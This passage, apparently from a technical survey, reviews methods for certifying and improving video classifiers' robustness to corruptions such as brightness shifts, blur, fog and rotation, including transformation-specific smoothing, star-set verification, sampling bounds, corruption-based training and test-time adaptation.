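A brightness shift of 10 grey levels moves the coin clip an L2 distance of about 10,970, far outside any ball that Gaussian smoothing can certify. But a single number describes the shift, so a guarantee against brightness shifts only has to cover the range of that number. Let θ again stand for the settings of a corruption, Θ for their permitted range and $c_\theta(x)$ for the corrupted clip. The goal is to show that

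$$f(c_\theta(x)) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

There are three main ways to guarantee robustness to a specified corruption. A tester can smooth the classifier over random settings of the corruption, compute every output that the permitted settings could produce, or draw settings at random and bound how often the label changes. The third method gives a weaker guarantee, because a few permitted settings may still change the label.

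### Smoothing over brightness and blur

*TSS* (transformation-specific smoothing; Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) replaces the pixel noise of ordinary smoothing with random amounts of the corruption itself. For brightness changes, the smoothed classifier brightens or darkens the clip many times, each time by a random amount ε with standard deviation σ, and returns the most common label.

If the camera has already brightened the clip by *a*, the base classifier receives a total shift of *a* + ε. The corruption has only moved the centre of the random shifts from 0 to *a*. The proof for Gaussian smoothing then applies in one dimension, and the label holds for every shift with

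$$|a| < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where *p* is again the lower bound on the probability of the leading label. With σ = 20 grey levels and 1,000 unanimous copies, at a failure rate of 0.001%, the guarantee covers shifts of up to 45 levels. Pixel noise with the same number of copies gave a radius too small for a shift of one level.

The guarantee for brightness shifts works because two shifts in a row equal a single shift. Li and colleagues call a corruption *resolvable* if applying it twice always equals applying it once with some other setting. Contrast changes, translation and Gaussian blur are also resolvable. For blur, the variances of the two kernels add.

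Blur variance cannot be negative, so Gaussian smoothing suits it poorly, and Li and colleagues find that an exponential distribution works better. The bound is short enough to derive. Suppose the smoothing draws a variance with mean *m*, and the camera has already blurred the clip with variance *a*. The density of the total variance is nowhere more than $e^{a/m}$ times the original density, so the chance of a wrong label grows by at most that factor, from 1 − *p* to $e^{a/m}(1-p)$. The leading label keeps its majority as long as this is below one half, which gives

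$$a < m\,\ln\frac{1}{2(1-p)}$$

If the classifier gives all 1,000 blurred copies the same label, the guarantee covers camera blur with a variance *a* of up to 3.8 times *m*, the mean variance of the smoothing blur. For example, if *m* is 4 square pixels, the guarantee covers camera blur with a σ of up to 3.9 pixels.

Real pictures follow these rules only approximately. A pixel that reaches white cannot get any brighter, so a brightness shift that clips part of the picture does not combine exactly with a second shift. Blurs also combine inexactly at the edges of the picture. A careful claim would exclude shifts that cause clipping.

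### Fog and rotation

Fog is not among the resolvable corruptions that Li and colleagues list, but the fog formula given earlier has the same property. Adding fog of density β₂ to a scene with fog of density β₁ gives

$$\big(x e^{-\beta_1 d} + a(1-e^{-\beta_1 d})\big)e^{-\beta_2 d} + a(1-e^{-\beta_2 d}) = x e^{-(\beta_1+\beta_2)d} + a\big(1-e^{-(\beta_1+\beta_2)d}\big)$$

where *a* is now the brightness of the fog. The densities add up, so the exponential bound should carry over to fog density. This is only algebra, and it still needs an experiment. The smoothed classifier would also need the distance *d* for every pixel while it runs. A fixed harbour camera could have a distance map of the quay, but not of each passing boat.

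Real fog also drifts and varies in density. Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, treat weather as a variation with no tractable closed-form description. They instead certify a path through the model's internal features, using text prompts to set its direction. In one example, a picture of a gyoza keeps its label until 77% of the way along the path towards "triangular". A prompt about fog would give the same kind of figure, but no one could convert it into a fog density or a visible distance.

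Rotation is harder to certify against than brightness changes because rotated pixels fall between the old ones, and software has to fill the new grid by averaging neighbours. Rotating a frame by 10° and then by 20° averages twice, which blurs it slightly more than a single 30° rotation. Li and colleagues therefore sample many angles within the range and certify a small ball of pixel changes around the picture at each one. They then prove that the picture at every angle in between falls inside one of the balls.

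This method certified 30.4% of ImageNet pictures against any rotation within ±30°. That is low for everyday use, but ordinary classifiers can do badly even against simple changes. In the same study, random brightness changes within ±40% cut an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8%.

*TSS* deals with still images, but its theorem also applies to a video if every frame receives the same brightness shift. Flicker is harder to guarantee against because it shifts each frame by a different amount. The setting is then a list of numbers, and the bound applies to the list's L2 norm. Over 16 frames, a shift of *b* in every frame has a norm of 4*b*, so the 45 levels in the example fall to 11.

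### Star sets

Smoothing gives a guarantee only for the smoothed classifier. Reachability analysis can give one for the original network, without using randomly perturbed copies of the input, by computing a set that contains every output the network could produce from a given set of inputs.

Tran, Bak and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars*, introduced a compact way to describe a set of images. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, present a verification tool that includes the video version, VolumeStar. Both use a star set:

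$$\Big\{\,c + \sum_{i=1}^{m}\alpha_i v_i \;:\; P\alpha \le q\,\Big\}$$

The anchor *c* is the clean clip. Each generator *v* has the same shape as the clip and gives one direction of change, and α determines how far the clip moves in that direction. The linear constraints $P\alpha \le q$ limit the values of α.

A brightness shift of up to 10 levels needs one generator, with a 1 in every position and the constraint −10 ≤ α ≤ 10. Flicker in the eight-frame coin clip needs eight generators, each with ones in a single frame and zeros elsewhere. Extra constraints could describe a slow flicker by requiring the shifts in neighbouring frames to differ by at most 2 levels. Letting every value change independently takes 1,204,224 generators.

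Some other corruptions fit this form. For blur, the generator can be the blurred clip minus the clean one, with α between 0 and 1. At α = 0.5, however, the result is the clean clip overlaid with the blurred one, which differs from a milder blur. A set containing every intermediate blur would need more generators.

### Through convolution and ReLU

A 3D convolution is linear apart from a constant called the bias, so it maps a star set to another star set exactly. The program applies the convolution with the bias to the anchor and without the bias to each generator, and it leaves the constraints unchanged.

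Suppose a filter covers two neighbouring pixels in two consecutive frames, with weights −3 and 1 in the first frame and 2 and 0 in the second. Each corruption below can change a pixel value by up to 10 levels.

| Corruption | Values that change together | Calculation | Largest change in the filter's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness shift of the whole clip | All | 10 × \|−3 + 1 + 2 + 0\| | 0 |
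| Fixed-pattern offsets | The same pixel in every frame | 10 × (\|−3 + 2\| + \|1 + 0\|) | 20 |
| Flicker | All pixels in one frame | 10 × (\|−3 + 1\| + \|2 + 0\|) | 40 |
| Independent changes | None | 10 × (3 + 1 + 2 + 0) | 60 |

A norm-based analysis has to allow for a change of 60 in every case, even though a brightness shift doesn't change this filter's output. In *Hybrid Robustness Verification for Spatio-Temporal Neural Networks*, Varghese, Wicker and Lomuscio (2026) use the same calculation to get exact bounds on the first layer's output, adding up the weights that share a parameter before taking absolute values.

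Most convolutional networks follow each convolution with a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Suppose a value is −1 + α, with α between −2 and 2. The ReLU leaves it unchanged when α exceeds 1 and outputs zero otherwise. An exact analysis splits the star set into one set for each case. With *N* values that could have either sign, it may produce 2ᴺ sets.

To avoid this, the program can keep a single, slightly larger set. It replaces the output of the ReLU with a new variable β and adds three constraints:

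$$\beta \ge 0, \qquad \beta \ge -1+\alpha, \qquad \beta \le 0.5 + 0.25\,\alpha$$

These bounds form a triangle that contains every true output and some impossible ones. After the last layer, the program checks whether the correct label has the highest score throughout the final set. If it does, the guarantee holds for every input in the original set. If not, the result is "unknown", because another label may match or beat the correct one only on impossible outputs.

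### What star sets have verified on video

*Robustness Verification of Video Classification Neural Networks* (Sasaki, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) introduced VolumeStar under the name VideoStar. Tumlin and colleagues tested the method on a classifier for four-frame videos of handwritten digits, and Varghese and colleagues reproduced its results on 16-frame clips of traffic signs. In both tests, every value in every frame could change independently up to a limit.

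| Clips | Largest change per value | Clips verified | Average time per clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 frames, digits | 1 grey level | 7 of 10 | 36 seconds |
| 4 frames, digits | 2 grey levels | 7 of 10 | 38 seconds |
| 4 frames, digits | 3 grey levels | 7 of 10 | 36 seconds |
| 16 frames, traffic signs | 1 grey level | 91.2% of 215 | 3.7 minutes |
| 16 frames, traffic signs | 2 grey levels | 74.9% of 215 | 7.7 minutes |
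| 16 frames, traffic signs | 3 grey levels | 57.2% of 215 | 17.4 minutes |

These are proofs for video networks, but the tasks are far easier than recognizing actions. The traffic-sign clips repeat a single photograph with slight jitter. Tumlin and colleagues present their tests as feasibility demonstrations and don't give the size of their video network. With ten clips, a 95% confidence interval for the verified share runs from about 35% to 93%.

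The verified sets include brightness shifts and flicker of up to 3 levels, along with every other change that small. A set with one generator for brightness might allow a much larger shift, but neither test used one.

A proof can still be hard when the input set has few generators, though. Tran and colleagues verified VGG16 and VGG19, two large image networks, on sets with a single direction of change. The sets covered at most two ten-millionths of the difference between a picture and an attacked copy. They conclude that the size of the input set affects performance more than any other factor. A wide brightness range would change the sign of many more values inside the network, and the verifier would need a split or a triangle for each one.

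*NNV3* also can't yet handle attention. This rules out TimeSformer, MViT and the V-JEPA encoders, and therefore most of the models that do best in corruption tests.

Varghese and colleagues trade precision for speed. One version of their method handles the first layer exactly, then uses a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. Their largest video network is a ResNet-18 with 3D convolutions, but for five classes from UCF-101 they used a smaller network with two convolutional layers, which takes 30 frames of 32 × 32 pixels. For patches whose values change by up to 0.001, certified accuracy was 19.4% with their method and 2.1% with an existing one. At 0.01, or about 2.6 grey levels if values run from 0 to 1, the figures were 12.3% and zero. However, the published table labels only the new method's figures as patch results, so the existing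 method may have been tested on a harder task.

Varghese and colleagues also report verifying 91% to nearly 100% of the traffic-sign clips in under 0.2 seconds each. They acknowledge that these figures are estimates, because they come from a version that samples points from the set instead of covering it. The estimates should not count as an improvement on the proofs in the table.

### Guarantees over motion

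A corruption can also change how things appear to move. *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos* (Wu and Kwiatkowska, 2019) measures such changes using optical flow, the distance and direction each pixel moves between two frames. It defines the maximum safe radius as the distance from the original flow to the nearest flow that changes the label.

To find the radius, the method places a grid over the possible flows, using a Lipschitz constant to make it fine enough that checking the grid points would detect any change of label between them. A gradient search looks for a flow that changes the label, and the distance of that flow from the original gives an upper bound on the radius. A second search works outward from the original flow and raises the lower bound.

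They applied this to a network that uses VGG16 to extract features from one frame per second and a recurrent layer to combine them. They used the UCF-101 dataset.

| Video | Lower bound (guaranteed safe) | Upper bound (known failure) |
|---|---|---|
| Hammer throw | 52.95 | 5,670.31 |
| Floor gymnastics | 146.61 | 2,100.45 |

For the hammer throw, the upper bound on the radius is 107 times the lower bound, so the true radius is largely unknown. If the guaranteed distance is spread evenly over the roughly 400,000 values in four flow fields (224 × 224 pixels, two values per pixel), each value can change by less than 0.1. Computing the gradient takes about 30 minutes per frame, and later updates of the lower bound can take hours.

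The method also gave a lower bound of 548.68 for brightening the hammer-throw video. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, this is equivalent to raising one colour frame by about 1.4 levels.

The Lipschitz constant limits the grid spacing in terms of changes to the video, but the grid consists of flows. Wu and Kwiatkowska note that the relation between changes to the video and changes to the flow depends on how software extracts the flow, but they don't work it out. Without this relation, it is hard to confirm that the grid is fine enough.

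### Counting failures among random corruptions

For a large transformer or a real video codec, the practical option is to sample. The tester declares a probability distribution for the settings, corrupts a clip with *n* independent draws and counts how often the label changes. If it never changes, then with confidence 1 − δ the failure rate is at most

$$1 - \delta^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

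If a classifier has no failures in 3,000 random draws of a corruption, the upper bound on its failure rate under that corruption is 0.1% at 95% confidence. With three failures, the bound would be 0.26%. The calculation requires no knowledge of the network and works for any corruption that software can simulate, including lost packets.

This bound applies to one clip. Testing 100 clips this way gives 100 separate bounds, about five of which could be wrong. For all 100 to hold at once with 95% confidence, each needs 99.95% confidence, which takes about 7,600 draws per clip.

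To bound the failure rate across a population of clips, the tester instead draws 3,000 clips independently from the camera's footage and corrupts each one once. If the label changes on 300 of them, the population's failure rate is below about 11% with 95% confidence. This does not bound the failure rate for any particular clip.

A classifier with a failure rate below 0.1% could also fail every time at one setting of the corruption. If a smear on the lens has 2,000 equally likely positions, the classifier could fail on every video with the smear in one of them, and this would add only 0.05% to the failure rate. The exhaustive search described earlier would find that position.

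### Using more than right and wrong

*PROVEN* (2018) combines a specified probability distribution for the corruption with the kind of analysis used in worst-case verification. Independent changes to different input values are rarely all at their most harmful at once, so *PROVEN* can certify larger changes than the worst-case methods it builds on by accepting a 0.01% chance of failure. The approach suits shot noise better than fog or dirt, whose changes are strongly correlated.

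*CC-Cert* (2021) uses the class probabilities of sampled outputs. Let *Z* be the largest change that a random corruption causes in any class probability, and let *d* be half the gap between the two highest probabilities on the clean input. The label cannot change while *Z* is below *d*. For any positive *t*, the Chernoff-Cramér inequality gives

$$P(Z \ge d) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}\big(e^{tZ}\big)}{e^{td}}$$

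*Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization* (2026) explains that the exact average is hard to compute, so *CC-Cert* estimates it from random draws. Because an estimate may be too low, *CC-Cert* repeats the calculation several times, takes the largest result and enlarges it by a safety factor.

The estimate is least reliable when harmful corruptions are rare but severe. Suppose one setting in 10,000 reverses the label and the others have no effect. A sample of 3,000 draws misses that setting 74% of the time, and the results look the same as for a perfectly robust classifier. No method can show with 95% confidence from 3,000 such draws that the failure rate is much below 0.1%, unless it assumes something about how *Z* varies. A smaller figure from *CC-Cert* therefore depends on such an assumption, and a simple count is easier to defend.

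*NNV3* also has a sampling mode that uses conformal inference. It trains a simple model to imitate the network, measures the imitation error on separate calibration inputs, and enlarges the predicted output set to allow for this error. With at least 99.9% confidence, a new input from the same distribution has at least a 99.9% chance of producing an output inside the set.

Tumlin and colleagues used 9,230 calibration inputs for each property. The binomial formula gives the same number if one input may fall outside the set, and 6,905 if none may. They tested this mode on TinyYOLO, which detects objects in still images, and verified three properties in 111 to 132 seconds each. The resulting set is useful for outputs with many parts, such as a list of detected objects. A video classifier gives only one label, so counting label changes provides a similar guarantee with less work.

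### When the corruption model is wrong

Every guarantee in this section depends on a description of the corruption, which for smoothing and star sets is a range of settings. The guarantee doesn't apply if the real clip lies even slightly outside that range. Storing a blurred clip as 8-bit video rounds each value by up to half a grey level, which is enough to move the clip off the single line of blurred clips that a star set describes. Covering the rounding errors would require an additional generator for every value.

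The corruption may also include an effect that the specification omits. For example, a camera that brightens a dark scene by amplifying the signal also amplifies the noise. A proof for brightness shifts of up to 45 levels doesn't cover this combination, however small the shift.

Sampling tolerates some mistakes in the declared distribution. If no setting is more than *k* times as likely on the real camera as in the test, then

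$$P_{\text{real}}(\text{failure}) \le k\,P_{\text{declared}}(\text{failure})$$

A bound of 0.1% becomes 1% if heavy fog is up to ten times as common as the tester assumed. But if the camera produces a corruption that the declared distribution leaves out, no finite multiplier *k* exists and the bound gives no guarantee. Fitting the settings to recordings from the camera reduces this risk, but cannot rule out a fault that the recordings don't contain.

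The table below compares the options. For methods that give a separate guarantee for each clip, the share of test clips that pass can still be used to estimate the share that would pass in the population.

| Corruption | Route | Main assumption | Guarantee covers | Largest video model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, contrast, Gaussian blur | Smoothing over settings (*TSS*) | Two corruptions in a row equal one | One clip, smoothed classifier | None, only image classifiers |
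| Rotation | *TSS* with sampled angles | Valid limit on interpolation error | One clip, smoothed classifier | None, only image classifiers |
| Small changes to any value, flicker, brightness | Star sets | Linear set of inputs, no attention layers | One clip | Small 3D network, 16 frames of traffic signs |
| Changes shared by several frames, patches | Exact first layer, then Lipschitz limits | Known region and known sharing | One clip | ResNet-18 with 3D convolutions |
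| Changes to apparent motion | Search over optical flow | Valid Lipschitz constant and fine enough grid | One clip | VGG16 with a recurrent layer, one frame per second |
| Any corruption that software can simulate | Counting, *CC-Cert* or conformal inference | Correct distribution, independent draws | One clip or a population, depending on the sample | None in these studies, though counting works at any size |

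## Training and adapting a classifier for corrupted video

The most direct way to prepare a classifier for corrupted video is to train it on corrupted clips. A classifier can also adapt to the footage it receives while in use. Both methods have raised accuracy in published tests, but training on one type of corruption often lowers accuracy under others, and some kinds of adaptation make a classifier less accurate.

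### Gaussian noise in the training clips

Adding Gaussian noise to training images often makes image classifiers more robust on average, as Kireev and colleagues found on CIFAR-10-C. Yi and colleagues tried the same on video with 3D ResNet-18, using noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.2. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test clips | Kinetics: no noise | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.2 | SSv2: no noise | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.2 |
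|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 66.2 | 63.6 | 57.8 | 53.0 | 47.5 | 45.7 |
| Shot noise | 47.7 | 61.9 | 60.7 | 34.1 | 43.9 | 46.4 |
| Rain | 45.8 | 50.6 | 46.6 | 21.9 | 28.5 | 36.5 |
| Fog | 40.5 | 28.7 | 14.0 | 38.0 | 25.5 | 25.1 |
| Contrast | 43.0 | 28.2 | 16.9 | 42.9 | 26.0 | 25.5 |
| Motion blur | 53.4 | 45.4 | 37.2 | 34.9 | 25.4 | 26.1 |
| Changed frame rate | 65.1 | 62.0 | 56.4 | 42.9 | 36.6 | 34.7 |
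| All twelve corruptions | 53.3 | 50.1 | 43.8 | 40.8 | 36.0 | 36.2 |

Noise training helped under shot noise and rain but hurt under the other ten corruptions. Yi and colleagues conjecture that fresh noise in every frame adds false temporal information. In the coin clip, the still table should look the same in consecutive frames, but noise of strength 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, typically changes each pixel by 36 grey levels from one frame to the next. A network trained on such clips may learn to ignore small differences between frames, including those caused by real motion.

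The results only partly support this conjecture. If noise hides motion, clean accuracy should fall more on SSv2 than on Kinetics. It did with the weaker noise, falling by 5.5 points on SSv2 and 2.6 on Kinetics, but with the stronger noise it fell by 7.3 points on SSv2 and 8.4 on Kinetics. Fog and contrast also account for almost half of the points lost on Kinetics with the weaker noise, although neither involves motion. Adversarially trained image networks have the same weakness, which Yin and colleagues attribute to a reliance on gradual changes across the picture. That would explain the losses on fog and contrast without any false motion.

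An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying only whether the noise changes between frames. One copy of the network would train on fresh noise in every frame, a second on a single noise pattern that stays fixed throughout each clip, and a third on clean clips. Each frame is equally noisy for the first two copies, but the fixed pattern adds no differences between frames where the scene is still. If false motion is the problem, the second copy should keep more of its accuracy than the first on clean SSv2 clips and under changed frame rates. If reliance on gradual changes is the problem, both noise-trained copies should do badly under fog.

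The experiment also needs a network that classifies each frame separately and averages the scores. Such a network cannot respond to motion, so if fresh noise lowers its accuracy just as much, false motion is not the main cause. Each version should be trained several times because the differences between versions may be only a few points.

### Training on a single corruption

Yi and colleagues trained twelve copies of 3D ResNet-18, each on a single corruption at severity 3, including the fog-trained network described earlier. Nine of the twelve had lower average accuracy under corruption than the network trained on clean clips, and one tied with it. The other two, trained on H.265 with ABR and on bit errors, were more accurate by less than a percentage point. On clean clips, ten of the twelve were less accurate than the network trained on clean clips.

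Specialized training can still pay off for a camera with one dominant corruption. Suppose training gains *g* points on clips with that corruption and loses *k* points on clean clips. If the camera produces only these two kinds of clip, the training raises overall accuracy when the corrupted share exceeds

$$\frac{k}{k+g}$$

| Corruption in training | Points gained on the same corruption | Points lost on clean clips | Corrupted share needed |
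|---|---|---|---|
| H.265 with CRF | 4.0 | 0.1 | 2% |
| Bit errors | 6.1 | 1.1 | 15% |
| Shot noise | 16.2 | 7.4 | 31% |
| Rain | 4.9 | 5.2 | 51% |
| Packet loss | 1.0 | 1.6 | 62% |
| Motion blur | 3.9 | 7.6 | 66% |
| Fog | 16.7 | 37.3 | 69% |

Training on compression or bit errors has little downside and is worthwhile even if only a modest share of the clips is corrupted. Training on fog alone makes sense only for a very foggy harbour. The smallest differences in the table are uncertain because the test has only about 2,000 clips.

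Training on one transmission fault also helps with similar ones. The network trained on bit errors scored 75.1% under packet loss, while the network trained on packet loss itself scored 73.0%. Training on one kind of H.265 compression also helped with the other. But training on shot noise lowered accuracy under low contrast from 54.0% to 44.2%.

Training on a mixture of clean clips and clips with several types of corruption might avoid some of these losses, but the experiment did not test this. In other experiments, the results of training on mixtures depend on the network and on what the mixture contains.

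### AugMix and PixMix

AugMix, which Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues published in 2020, varies the training pictures without copying any particular corruption. It passes a picture through several short chains of random operations, such as rotation, shearing and reducing the number of tones. It then blends the results with each other and with the original:

$$x_{\text{mix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_i w_i\,T_i(x)$$

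Here $T_i$ is a chain of operations, the weights $w_i$ add up to 1, and *m* is the share of the original picture. All the weights are random. AugMix also adds a training loss that penalizes the network for giving different class probabilities to the original and two altered versions.

*RobustFormer* (Bastola, Paudel and colleagues, 2024) lists AugMix's errors on ImageNet-C relative to AlexNet. AugMix's average is about 65%, compared with 76.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The relative error fell from 78% to 59% under motion blur and from 75% to 65% under fog, so AugMix avoids the losses under fog that noise training causes. The error stayed at 57% for contrast and rose from 71% to 74% for elastic distortion.

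These are results for still images. On video, sampling a new rotation for every frame would make the picture shake, which could teach the network to ignore real movement. Sampling the operations once per clip avoids this.

PixMix mixes training pictures with fractals and images generated to show what a network's features respond to. Schiappa and colleagues extended it to video by mixing a different fractal into every frame. This adds changes between frames that are unrelated to the action, much as noise sampled separately for each frame does.

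One study compared PixMix with training on corrupted clips, using a convolutional ResNet-50 and the transformer MViT. Both networks were pretrained on Kinetics-400 before training on UCF101. Each spatially corrupted training clip had speckle noise, Gaussian noise or rotation at severities 1 to 3. The spatial test used shot noise, impulse noise, fixed rotation and translation at severities 4 and 5. A separate set of training clips had shuffled, frozen or resampled frames, and a mixed set drew on both groups.

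The ResNet-50 became more robust after training with spatial corruptions or PixMix, but less robust after training with the mixed set. Schiappa and colleagues conclude that training on corrupted data helps convolutional networks more than transformers.

On UCF101-DS, a set of unusual real videos, training on spatial corruptions helped two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and X3D, but not a third, R(2+1)D. R(2+1)D was on average 1.6 times as accurate without PixMix as with it. MViT, a transformer, did worse after every type of corrupted training, but one transformer is too few to show that transformers in general gain nothing from such training.

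The gains for ResNet-50 are consistent with the losses that Yi and colleagues found for 3D ResNet-18. Three of the four corruptions in the spatial test closely resemble ones in the training clips, and none resembles fog or low contrast. 3D ResNet-18 also gained on shot noise after training on Gaussian noise, but its average fell because the test included so many other corruptions.

### RobustFormer's wavelet pretraining

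*RobustFormer* changes how the network represents the training clips instead of corrupting them. It uses a wavelet transform, which splits a signal into coarse content and fine detail. In the simplest case, the transform replaces two neighbouring values, such as 100 and 110, with one number proportional to their average and another proportional to their difference. Applying this over height, width and time gives eight sets of numbers, one of which contains only averages. Averaging over two rows, two columns and two frames cuts independent noise to 35% of its strength.

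Bastola and colleagues combine this with masked pretraining. The network first learns to reconstruct the hidden content of clips that are 90% masked, then learns to classify clean clips. Different versions average the detail with the coarse content, leave the detail out, or keep it as separate inputs. Some versions also remove detail when computing how strongly patches attend to each other, but keep it in the information patches exchange. This avoids the inverse transform that earlier wavelet networks needed.

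The best versions had a mean corruption error of 55.3% on ImageNet-C, compared with 58.8% for MAE, a similar network without wavelets. The relative error of the version that leaves out detail fell from 55.1% to 45.6% under pixelation but rose from 53.7% to 54.4% under fog. Bastola and colleagues also report 2.5% higher accuracy on clean images, so part of the lower corruption error may come from the classifier being better overall.

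The gain almost disappears on video. On Kinetics400-P, RobustFormer kept 86% to 87% of its clean accuracy, and VideoMAE, the corresponding network without wavelets, kept 86%. The version that averages in the detail did better under motion blur (89% against 85%) but worse under Gaussian noise (85% against 88%), although the design's stated purpose is to resist noise. The older MViT kept 91% overall, mainly because RobustFormer and VideoMAE both did very badly when the picture shifted from frame to frame.

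One version's absolute robustness score of 0.96 under camera motion looks like a misprint. The other versions score 0.85 or 0.86. A score of 0.96 means that accuracy fell by 4 points, while the same version's relative score of 0.68 means that it fell by 32%. Both could be true only if clean accuracy were 12.5%. The 0.96 also raises the version's average absolute robustness from about 0.93 to 0.95, the highest in the comparison.

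### ViTTA: matching the statistics of clean video

Training has to anticipate the corruption, but test-time adaptation responds to the corruption that actually occurs. It updates the network using incoming clips that nobody has labelled. Lin, Mirza and colleagues (2022), in *Video Test-Time Adaptation for Action Recognition*, introduced ViTTA, which assumes that corruption changes the typical values of the network's internal features. It works as follows:

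1. Before use, compute the mean $\hat\mu$ and variance $\hat\sigma^2$ of each feature over the clean training videos. ViTTA uses features from the last two of the network's four blocks.
2. When a clip arrives, select frames from it twice, which gives two slightly different views. Compute the mean and variance of each feature over both views.
3. Add these values to running averages μ and σ², giving the new clip a weight of 0.1 and the previous averages a weight of 0.9.
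4. Change the network's weights slightly to reduce the loss below.
5. Classify the clip with the updated network.

The loss is

$$L = \sum_{l}\Big(\|\mu_l-\hat\mu_l\|_1 + \|\sigma_l^2-\hat\sigma_l^2\|_1\Big) + 0.1\sum_{v=1}^{2}\|p_v-\bar p\|_1$$

where *l* runs over the chosen layers, $p_v$ is the list of class probabilities for view *v*, and $\bar p$ is their average. The notation ‖·‖₁ means the sum of absolute values. The first part pulls the features back towards their values on clean video, and the second makes the two views agree.

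Suppose a feature has a mean of 2.0 on clean clips and fog lowers it to 1.0. If the network stayed the same, the running mean would be 1.9 after one foggy clip and about 1.5 after seven. The network therefore responds gradually, and one odd clip has little influence.

Lin and colleagues tested ViTTA at severity 5 on twelve corruptions: five types of noise (Gaussian, salt, pepper, shot and impulse), three types of blur (defocus, motion and zoom), JPEG and H.265 compression, low contrast, and rain. They did not test fog, bit errors, packet loss or changes in frame rate. The convolutional network they used, TANet, differs in design from the TAM network that Yi and colleagues tested.

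On Kinetics-400, ViTTA raised TANet's average accuracy under corruption from 37.2% to 48.7%. In a test that processed eight clips at a time, accuracy rose from 28.5% to 48.0% under Gaussian noise and from 25.7% to 46.8% under low contrast, but only from 13.9% to 14.2% under H.265 compression. This is probably because matching average feature values can compensate for a change in contrast but cannot restore detail that the encoder has discarded.

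Adapting to and classifying a 16-frame clip took 0.159 seconds and used 6.5 gigabytes of memory on an Nvidia A6000 graphics card. A faster version with one view and one block took 0.098 seconds but lowered average accuracy on UCF101 from 78.2% to 75.4%. T3A, which adjusts only the final classification step, took 0.042 seconds. At 0.159 seconds per clip, one card could process four-second clips from about 25 cameras. But each camera would need its own copy of the network, since adapting to fog on one camera could harm the results on another.

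The operator can also stop adapting the network after a while. Updating on only the first 1,000 clips (a little over an hour of video at four seconds per clip) reduced accuracy by less than 3% compared with updating on all of them. However, the frozen network would not adapt to later changes in the corruption.

ViTTA needs only the statistics of the original training videos, not the videos themselves. Accuracy on UCF101 was 74.5% with statistics from Kinetics-400, 65.6% with statistics from SSv2, and 51.4% without adaptation. The choice of reference statistics therefore affects accuracy. Footage from a fixed camera above a loading bay may differ from YouTube videos even when it is uncorrupted, so clean recordings from that camera may be a better reference.

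### TeCo: confident labels and smooth features

*Temporal Coherent Test-Time Optimization for Robust Video Classification* (Yi, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents TeCo, a method that assumes a good classifier is confident and that its features change smoothly from frame to frame.

TeCo selects frames from each clip in two ways. Frames spread across the whole clip go through the full network, which produces class probabilities $p_k$. Consecutive frames from one part of the clip go through only the early layers, which produce features $h_t$ for each moment *t*. An attention step gives more weight to parts of the clip where little changes. The loss is

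$$L = -\sum_k p_k\ln p_k \;+\; \beta\sum_t\|h_t-h_{t-1}\|_1$$

The first term is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With two labels, it is 0.67 for probabilities of 60% and 40%, and 0.33 for 90% and 10%. The second term penalizes features that change abruptly between frames, as they do under noise. In the main tests, β was 1. TeCo updates all the weights in the early layers. Later in the network, it updates only the normalization layers, which rescale features to a standard range. Those layers begin with a blend of statistics from the training clips and the corrupted clips.

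Neither loss term uses the true label, so both would be zero for a useless classifier whose features never change and which gives every clip the same label with full confidence. To avoid this, TeCo relies on a good starting point, few updates and limits on which weights can change. Strong smoothing could also suppress real motion, which would do more harm on SSv2 than on Kinetics.

TeCo raised 3D ResNet-18's average accuracy across all twelve corruptions from 49.4% to 56.9% on the Kinetics subset and from 39.3% to 45.7% on the SSv2 subset. Under the strongest contrast corruption on Kinetics, the adapted network scored 46.7% and the unadapted one 12%. Most of the average gain came from minimizing entropy and from the choice of weights to update. Without the consecutive frames and the smoothness term, the averages were still 55.9% on Kinetics and 44.4% on SSv2.

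The test was easier than live use. TeCo went through all the corrupted test clips once, updating the network in batches of 32, and then classified the same clips with the network frozen. On a live stream, the first clips must be classified before the later ones exist. Adaptation was fairly quick, though, with average accuracy on the Kinetics subset rising from 49.6% to 55.3% after 40 batches, or 1,280 clips. Yi and colleagues don't report TeCo's time per clip, but each clip needs an update based on two sets of frames and then a separate run to classify it.

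### How much of the loss adaptation recovers

The ViTTA and TeCo studies used different corruptions, severities and test procedures, so their accuracies aren't directly comparable. But within each study, we can look at what share of the accuracy lost to corruption was recovered by the method.

| Method and network | Test videos | Clean | Corrupted | After adaptation | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
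| ViTTA, TANet | UCF101 | 96.7% | 51.4% | 78.2% | 59% |
| ViTTA, TANet | Kinetics-400 | 71.6% | 37.2% | 48.7% | 33% |
| ViTTA, TANet | SSv2 | 60.0% | 24.3% | 38.0% | 38% |
| ViTTA, Video Swin | UCF101 | 97.3% | 78.5% | 84.6% | 33% |
| ViTTA, Video Swin | Kinetics-400 | 75.3% | 47.2% | 52.1% | 18% |
| ViTTA, Video Swin | SSv2 | 66.4% | 42.2% | 48.5% | 26% |
| TeCo, 3D ResNet-18 | Kinetics subset | 61.7% | 49.4% | 56.9% | 61% |
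| TeCo, 3D ResNet-18 | SSv2 subset | 52.2% | 39.3% | 45.7% | 50% |
| TeCo, MViTv2-S | Kinetics subset | 84.4% | 77.9% | 80.1% | 34% |
| TeCo, MViTv2-S | SSv2 subset | 56.8% | 48.1% | 48.5% | 5% |

Both methods recovered a smaller share of the accuracy lost to corruption for the transformers, Video Swin and MViTv2-S, than for the convolutional networks. Switching to a better network can also improve accuracy more than adaptation does. On SSv2, unadapted Video Swin was more accurate under corruption than adapted TANet. On the Kinetics subset, unadapted MViTv2-S was 21 points ahead of the adapted 3D ResNet-18. An operator with enough computing power should therefore consider a better network first.

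Both methods are also older than the V-JEPA 2 encoders. If the pattern in the table holds, adaptation may help these newer models less, but this would need to be tested on them.

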